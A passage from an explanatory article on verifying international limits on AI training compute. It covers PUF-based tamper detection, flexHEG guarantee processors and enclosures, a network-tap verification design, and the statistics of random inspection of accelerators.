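A host who wants to remove the warheads needs another way to produce the right responses. Tobisch and colleagues considered four.

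Recording every response would take far too long. A mirror has to turn by about 44 degrees to change the response clearly, so each has about eight useful positions. Twenty mirrors therefore have about 10¹⁸ combined settings, which would take about 15 billion years to measure.

Building an identical room would require copying every reflecting surface very closely. The inspector can make this harder by bringing in irregular objects, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil. The researchers did not try to build a copy.

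A detailed simulation would have to solve for about a trillion unknowns within seconds. The largest simulations of this kind were about a thousand times smaller and needed a supercomputer.

Machine learning is the most serious threat, as it was for the arbiter PUF. The team trained several kinds of model on up to 1.28 million responses. The best was a neural network, but with 16 or 20 moving mirrors its predictions were not accurate enough to pass. But its errors shrank steadily with more data. By extrapolation, about 3 million responses would be enough to imitate the room with 16 mirrors, and 11 million with 20. The host could collect these in about two and eight weeks, respectively.

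The prototype would therefore be too weak for a treaty that lasts years, so Tobisch and colleagues propose adding mirrors. If the amount of data needed keeps growing as it did between 16 and 20 mirrors, 40 mirrors would protect the room for about eight years. This estimate is very rough because it extends a trend from only two points, both of them extrapolations. A better learning method would also shorten the time.

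The slow motors are an advantage here because the host has to wait for the mirrors to turn, whereas an arbiter PUF responds almost instantly. Fitting faster motors would disturb the room.

### Reaction time, false alarms and repairs

| | Battery-backed mesh | PUF cover | Radio in a server | Radio in a room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to an intruder | immediate, even when the device is off | under a second when running, otherwise at the next start | after a few seconds | at the next query that the inspector can check |
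| Consequence | erases the keys | the device can't derive its key | alarm, meant to erase the keys | the inspector rejects the response |
| Battery needed when off | yes | no | yes | not applicable, since the apparatus must keep running |
| Likely causes of false alarms | heat, cold, flat battery | heat, cold, ageing | fans, heat, loss of power | changes in temperature and humidity |
| Access for repairs | none | none | the owner can open the case and take a new reference | the inspector has to return |
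| Size tested | expansion card | 14 cm square | server 76 cm deep | container 6 m long |

A false alarm causes the most trouble in the first three designs, because the device loses its keys and someone has to install new ones or replace the device. In the room, the inspector has to query again or, at worst, make a trip.

The larger systems are also less sensitive. The PUF cover responds to a hole a fraction of a millimetre wide, but the room system has been tested only on objects the size of a drum. Tobisch and colleagues tested it in a closed, still room but suggest using it for data centres, where it would have to cope with running fans and with technicians coming and going.

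A server with radio sensing is the easiest of the four to repair, because its owner can open the case, replace a part and record a new reference. This suits an owner who wants to keep thieves out. But if the owner is the suspect, he could fit an interposer and then enrol the altered server as if it were untouched. An inspector would have to control the enrolment herself and return after every repair.

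## Proposals for AI accelerators

If two rival governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check that the other's declared accelerators are present, unaltered and doing only permitted work. A signed attestation covers some of this, but only if the key is still secret and the chip's maker is honest. Researchers have therefore proposed adding seals, enclosures and separate checking devices, some borrowed from nuclear safeguards.

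One detailed proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a *guarantee processor* that checks what an accelerator is doing and a *secure enclosure* that protects the equipment from tampering. The paper's target for large-scale use is 2027, because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might go on using them for years.

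### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor is a small computer with access to the accelerator's data. It checks the accelerator's work against the agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. The owner can show this certificate to an inspector without revealing the AI model or the training data.

A separate processor is easier to trust than the accelerator because it is simpler and its designers can publish the full design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, so that a hidden flaw in one would not decide the outcome. Each processor could be fairly slow, since Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of only one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which takes about half a percent of the chip's computing power.

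In the version Petrie and Aarne prefer, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the accelerator's own records of its work. The guarantee processor has to keep up with this traffic, which is easier further from the chip because an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory but only 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network. They think the most promising place is the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the data-centre network, because operators can already replace it with another company's. A device there can't observe what the accelerators inside one server send each other, though.

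One example of a check is counting arithmetic operations, which an agreement might cap for a training run. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and passes its result back. If each guarantee processor kept only a running total, B's total of 3,000 would already include A's 2,000 operations, so A's processor would count them twice and record 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each processor keep a separate entry for every accelerator and attach the whole list to the data it sends. A's processor then records the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

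A developer could evade the cap by stopping when it is reached, saving the partly trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. To slow this down, the processor could refuse outside data unless an auditor had approved it or had seen it some months earlier. With a three-month delay, a training run ten times the permitted size would take more than two years.

The rules would need updating as AI changes, and whoever controls the updates could shut down another country's accelerators. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the processor accept an update only if an agreed number of parties have signed it.

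One existing prototype checks an accelerator by measuring its power consumption in fine detail, but it does not include the enclosure.

### Three kinds of enclosure

An owner who can open the machine could feed the guarantee processor false data or steal its key. How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what it must do under the agreement.

A **tamper-evident** enclosure is enough for checking past use when the owner wants to stay in the agreement while cheating in secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras, which data centres typically already have. They expect this approach to be quicker to develop than the alternatives because it probably needs no battery or way of disabling the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the same series, recommends the same approach for accelerators already in use.

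Petrie and Aarne know that the Los Alamos team defeated such seals but doubt that anyone could do so on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. At 1.4 minutes each, the mean time in the largest Los Alamos sample, one practised person could defeat 10,000 seals in about 233 hours, or six working weeks. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the cameras and on the people who might notice someone working on the racks for that long.

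A **tamper-responding** enclosure is necessary if the agreement has to bind the owner in future. A government that openly abandons a treaty won't care about broken seals, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this: a damaging voltage surge from charged capacitors, permanent changes to tiny switches spread through the chip, and a small heat-producing charge. Capacitors would be the easiest to add to existing designs, while the switches have to be part of the chip from the start. Like the IBM cards, such an enclosure needs a battery.

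A PUF-based enclosure, like the capacitive cover that Immler and colleagues built, itself supplies the device's key and needs no battery. Petrie and Aarne name three limits.

First, deriving the key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The enclosure would therefore also need active sensors whenever the accelerator is running.

An accelerator that loses its key can also keep computing unless it needs the key to work. The manufacturer could make the key necessary by encrypting something essential, such as the firmware. But a state that got hold of one unencrypted copy could use it on all its accelerators, and a single employee of the manufacturer might be able to leak one.

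The last problem, which SRAM PUFs share, is that an attacker may be able to read the key with fine probes or a laser while the chip is using it. A strong PUF could supply many different keys, so the chip wouldn't have to expose the same one repeatedly, but this doesn't help with stored data, which the chip can decrypt only with the key that encrypted it. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires that carry the key without first destroying the PUF.

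### Chip, board, tray, rack or building

An AI accelerator is much harder to wrap than the small cards that older enclosures protect because it gives off so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. One that surrounds both has to let air or liquid through. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, with a radio sensor that monitors the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that transfers its heat to a second loop at the wall.

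Repairs are the other difficulty. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. That is at most about 360 hardware faults, or 0.15 per accelerator per year. The table applies this rate and the B200's heat output to enclosures of different sizes. The board, tray and rack are those of Nvidia's NVL72 system.

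| Enclosure around | Accelerators inside | Heat from the accelerators | Hardware faults a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | 0.15 |
| A board | 2 | 2.4 kW | 0.3 |
| A tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | 0.6 |
| A rack | 72 | 86 kW | 11 |
| A building | 10,000 | 12 MW | 1,500 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because newer accelerators may fail more or less often and a restart fixes some faults. But it shows why permanently sealing a rack is a problem. If one fault in ten permanently disabled an accelerator, a rack would lose about one a year and need five or six spares to last five years, adding over 7% to the number bought. Spares also work better in an NVL72 rack than in Google's systems. The NVL72 connects its accelerators through central switches and can run with one accelerator missing, whereas Google's accelerators pass data along a grid, where a dead one obstructs the flow.

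A small enclosure rarely needs opening, the manufacturer can fit it early in the supply chain, and an attacker may need a focused ion beam to get at the circuits. But all the data that leaves it is exposed and needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's fast links to other accelerators would take about 3% of its computing power. An enclosure around a whole NVL72 rack would keep those links inside, so only the slower traffic to the wider network would need encryption, which would take about 0.5%.

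Larger enclosures are also quicker to design, since they can follow the standard dimensions of a rack instead of the details of each board. However, they have more surface to defend, and one successful break-in exposes more accelerators. A building-sized enclosure would have around four faults a day, so technicians would go in and out constantly, and protection would depend more on guards and cameras than on the walls. Petrie and Aarne favour putting smaller enclosures inside larger ones, because an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools up to an inner one.

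### Attackers with a state's resources

Like Staat and colleagues, Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the best enclosures. They still conclude that a state could probably get through them, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. A hardware-security expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had got hold of. The examples that Baker and colleagues give, which include a graduate student breaking an Intel security component with a laptop, are mostly flaws in chips and their software. This makes them weaker evidence about a mesh that an attacker has to cut through.

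The cost of attacking each device matters because some violations require opening many more devices than others. Even an expensive and unreliable attack could be enough to steal a model, which may require opening only one enclosure, but useless to a government that wants to escape a limit on training and has to open thousands.

States could also weaken the enclosure in advance. Both sides of a treaty would probably help design it, and Petrie and Aarne warn that one side might steer the design towards a material or layout that a certain laser can defeat. Manufacturers usually protect such designs partly by keeping them secret. Rivals can't keep the design secret from each other, because each would want to study it before relying on it, and what they learned would also help them attack it.

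### What the verification reports rely on

Reports on verifying AI agreements treat enclosures as one option among many. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, begin with the problem of locating accelerators. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leaves. Alternatively, each chip could attest to its own location, but this fails if someone extracts its key. Inspections could start as soon as governments allowed them, while most of the methods in the report need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart therefore emphasise access, arguing that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology.

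Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Tamper evidence matters most in the first three. The chips' security features, for example, must be at least tamper-evident, and inspectors would have to examine randomly chosen chips for signs of interference.

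To keep track of individual chips, Baker and colleagues propose following random samples from the factory to their destruction, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. If a fingerprint on the package, such as Purdue's pattern of gold particles, worked as well on real packages as on bare silicon, an inspector could use it to identify a chip without powering the chip up or trusting its maker.

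The reports differ somewhat on how soon this could be ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of flexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Five months later, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a tamper-evident enclosure alone would take one to three years and 2 to 10 person-years of work. Three years would run into 2028, past their own target. They also wanted an outside red team to test the result.

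Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems. They expect states to be able to get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Waiting for better chips would be expensive, because replacing 4 million data-centre GPUs, roughly the number Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

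### A design that puts little trust in seals

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya gives PUFs and seals only a supporting role. Cankaya calls them a helpful layer of defence but thinks full protection against a highly capable adversary is unlikely soon, if ever. Cameras, sensors or guards would therefore have to watch the equipment constantly, and inspectors would occasionally check any seals and the devices' origin.

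Cankaya also rejects the idea of a chip that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only the small amounts of other elements added to the silicon. This leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side relies only on its own processors:

1. The host groups its accelerators, perhaps a few hundred at a time, so that all their outside connections pass through devices called network taps.
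2. The taps compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The host keeps the traffic itself or a way to reproduce it.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data in a closed facility on its own site.
4. Computers trusted by the different parties each repeat the accelerators' calculations and check them against the agreed rules.
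5. A short verdict leaves the facility if the computers agree. If they don't, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

The host can't change its records afterwards, because they would no longer match the hashes. The inspectors have to know that the accelerators have no other way to communicate, such as a hidden cable or radio link, but they don't have to know which chip did a calculation.

Using taps reduces the identity problem but doesn't remove it. A host could replace a tap with one that ignores some of the traffic, so inspectors would still need to recognise each tap and notice if someone had opened it. But there would be far fewer taps than accelerators, and they should be easier to seal because they give off much less heat.

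Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret. The state would still have to defeat every layer at once each time it cheated on the real system.

### How many accelerators to inspect

Random sampling works for accelerators much as it would have for the servers in the Super Micro warehouse. Suppose a host declares 10,000 accelerators and has altered 100. If an inspector examines *n* chosen at random, the chance that she misses all the altered ones is

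(9,900/10,000) × (9,899/9,999) × (9,898/9,998) × …, with *n* factors

The chance of finding no altered machines falls below 5% at 294 inspections, so about 295 give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya calculates this chance with the simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of machines that are altered and *n* is the number of inspections. The formula allows the same machine to be picked twice and gives 299 inspections.

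If each inspection catches only half of the altered machines it examines, she needs about 590. The number also depends heavily on how many machines the host has altered:

| Declared | Altered | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 295 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 29,500 |

The first and third figures are encouraging because a large-scale violation is easy to detect even in an enormous stock. Baker and colleagues are concerned with the use of thousands of chips for months at a time, so an inspector could reasonably accept a low chance of finding 100. Detection also doesn't have to be certain. Cankaya argues that a government will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught is greater than the expected gain. A 50% chance of detection might be enough to deter a government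 with a lot to lose.

The calculation assumes that the inspector can reach any accelerator she picks. Suppose that 2% of the accelerators, or 200, are away for repair at any time. The host could include all 100 altered ones among them, and she would never find any. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheat to report altered devices as lost, which would also keep them from being inspected. The inspector would have to treat a missing accelerator as a failed inspection unless she could go and examine it.

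The number of inspections also depends on whether the seals are on racks or on individual accelerators. At 72 per rack, the 10,000 accelerators fill about 139 racks. If the inspector checks only the rack seals, a host who has put all 100 altered accelerators in two racks has two bad seals to hide instead of 100. The inspector then needs to check 108 of the 139 racks for a 95% chance of finding one. This is less work than 295 separate inspections of accelerators, but it covers more than three-quarters of the site.

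A check that misses half of the altered machines might catch all clumsy tampering and miss all skilled tampering, rather than miss machines at random. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the host has a method the check can't detect. Then 295 inspections give about a 48% chance of detecting tampering, and inspecting all 10,000 machines raises this only to 50%. It would be better to spend the effort on a different kind of check, or on a red team that looks for such methods first.

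### Accelerators that nobody declared

Random inspection covers only the machines on the host's list. The host could have another 10,000 accelerators in an undeclared building even if every seal in the declared data centre is genuine and intact. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared accelerators as a separate task. They note that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If that violation is hiding accelerators, better seals on the declared ones would make little difference.

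Tags can still help, because an untagged accelerator would be evidence of a violation, like an untagged weapon in Fetter and Garwin's proposal. Tags also let inspectors compare totals. If factory records show that 12,000 accelerators went to a country that declares 10,000, the government has to account for the other 2,000, and it can't do so by showing inspectors the same machines at two sites.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites. Chip totals are only as accurate as the factory records. Smuggled chips make those records wrong, and so would a factory that the inspectors didn't know about. Companies also sold millions of accelerators before any such records began, but Baker and colleagues think inspectors could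 still establish the owners and locations of many of them.

For the rest, verification would depend on people. A hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and the government will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

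### Enrolment between rivals

A company that enrols its own servers can rely on its own staff to take the first readings, keep them and attach the devices, but two governments that distrust each other have to decide who does each of these tasks.

Public keys are the easiest case because they aren't secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party watching the devices being made publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that anyone can compare the tables. A difference would show that one party had made a mistake or changed an entry. The comparison would not show whether someone had copied a private key before the device left the factory.

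Photographs of a seal or an optical tag can work in much the same way. If both sides sign each image when they take it and keep a copy, neither can later replace the image without the other noticing. A strong PUF is harder to handle because the inspector has to record its secret list of responses with her own equipment inside the host's building, and the host will want to know what else that equipment can record.

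A seal or sensor that a rival's inspectors attach to the host's accelerator could contain a microphone, a transmitter or something that damages the accelerator. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published designs, and that the host scan the devices and take apart a random sample. If 5% of a large delivery of seals contain a transmitter, taking apart 59 gives the host a 95% chance of finding at least one. The host has to choose the sample after delivery, and the inspectors have to guard the remaining seals until they attach them, so that neither side can change the seals in between.

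Inspectors also need to be watched. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors continuously. Cankaya adds that the host could require inspection teams to include people from different backgrounds, who would watch each other.

Repairs make enrolment a continuing task. At the fault rate in Meta's training run, a site with 10,000 accelerators would have about four hardware faults a day. If only one in ten meant opening a sealed machine, inspectors would have to seal and enrol a machine every two or three days. They would need to live nearby or let the host's technicians attach seals on camera. The second option would expose them to a dishonest installer.

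### Cost, secrets and false alarms

Data-centre owners are likely to object to the cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would accept an increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from leadership. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a $30,000 accelerator, 1% is $300, much less than the cost of the spares in a permanently sealed rack.

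Sampling keeps the cost of inspection down, but some inspections may destroy the chip. Destroying 295 accelerators worth $30,000 each would cost nearly $9 million, about 3% of the value of a stock of 10,000. Inspectors could use a cheaper examination for most of the sample and take only a few chips to a laboratory, but they would then have much less than a 95% chance of finding tampering hidden inside the chips.

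Owners will also worry about their secrets, since a guarantee processor next to the accelerator could read the model and the data. FlexHEG would do all the checking on the device and release only a certificate. In Cankaya's system, inspectors receive hashes and short verdicts, which can still leak a little information. A compromised computer could deliberately cause a disagreement, and each such fault can send the inspectors one bit, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults.

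Sabotage is harder to rule out. If an enclosure can destroy an accelerator, a rival who learns how to trigger it could destroy many of them. Requiring several parties to approve software updates makes a malicious update harder, but doesn't help if a blow, a power failure or a radio signal can trigger the sensors. This is a good reason to start with tamper-evident enclosures, since a false alarm from one would at worst cause a dispute.

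Such arguments could be frequent. If a check wrongly reports tampering on 1% of untouched accelerators, an honest host would face about three false accusations on average in a round of 295 inspections, and would have a 95% chance of facing at least one. The same number of inspections, using a check that never misses tampering, would have the same 95% chance of catching a host that had altered 1% of its machines.

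Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, but that a cheat can pass off violations as accidents if they excuse every fault. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand for its typical false alarms and agreeing on steps for investigating them. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the accelerators concerned and partial penalties.

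A second test of the suspect machines would remove most of the false alarms. If it also had a 1% error rate and its errors were independent of the first test's, an honest host would have about a 3% chance in each round of having at least one machine fail both tests.
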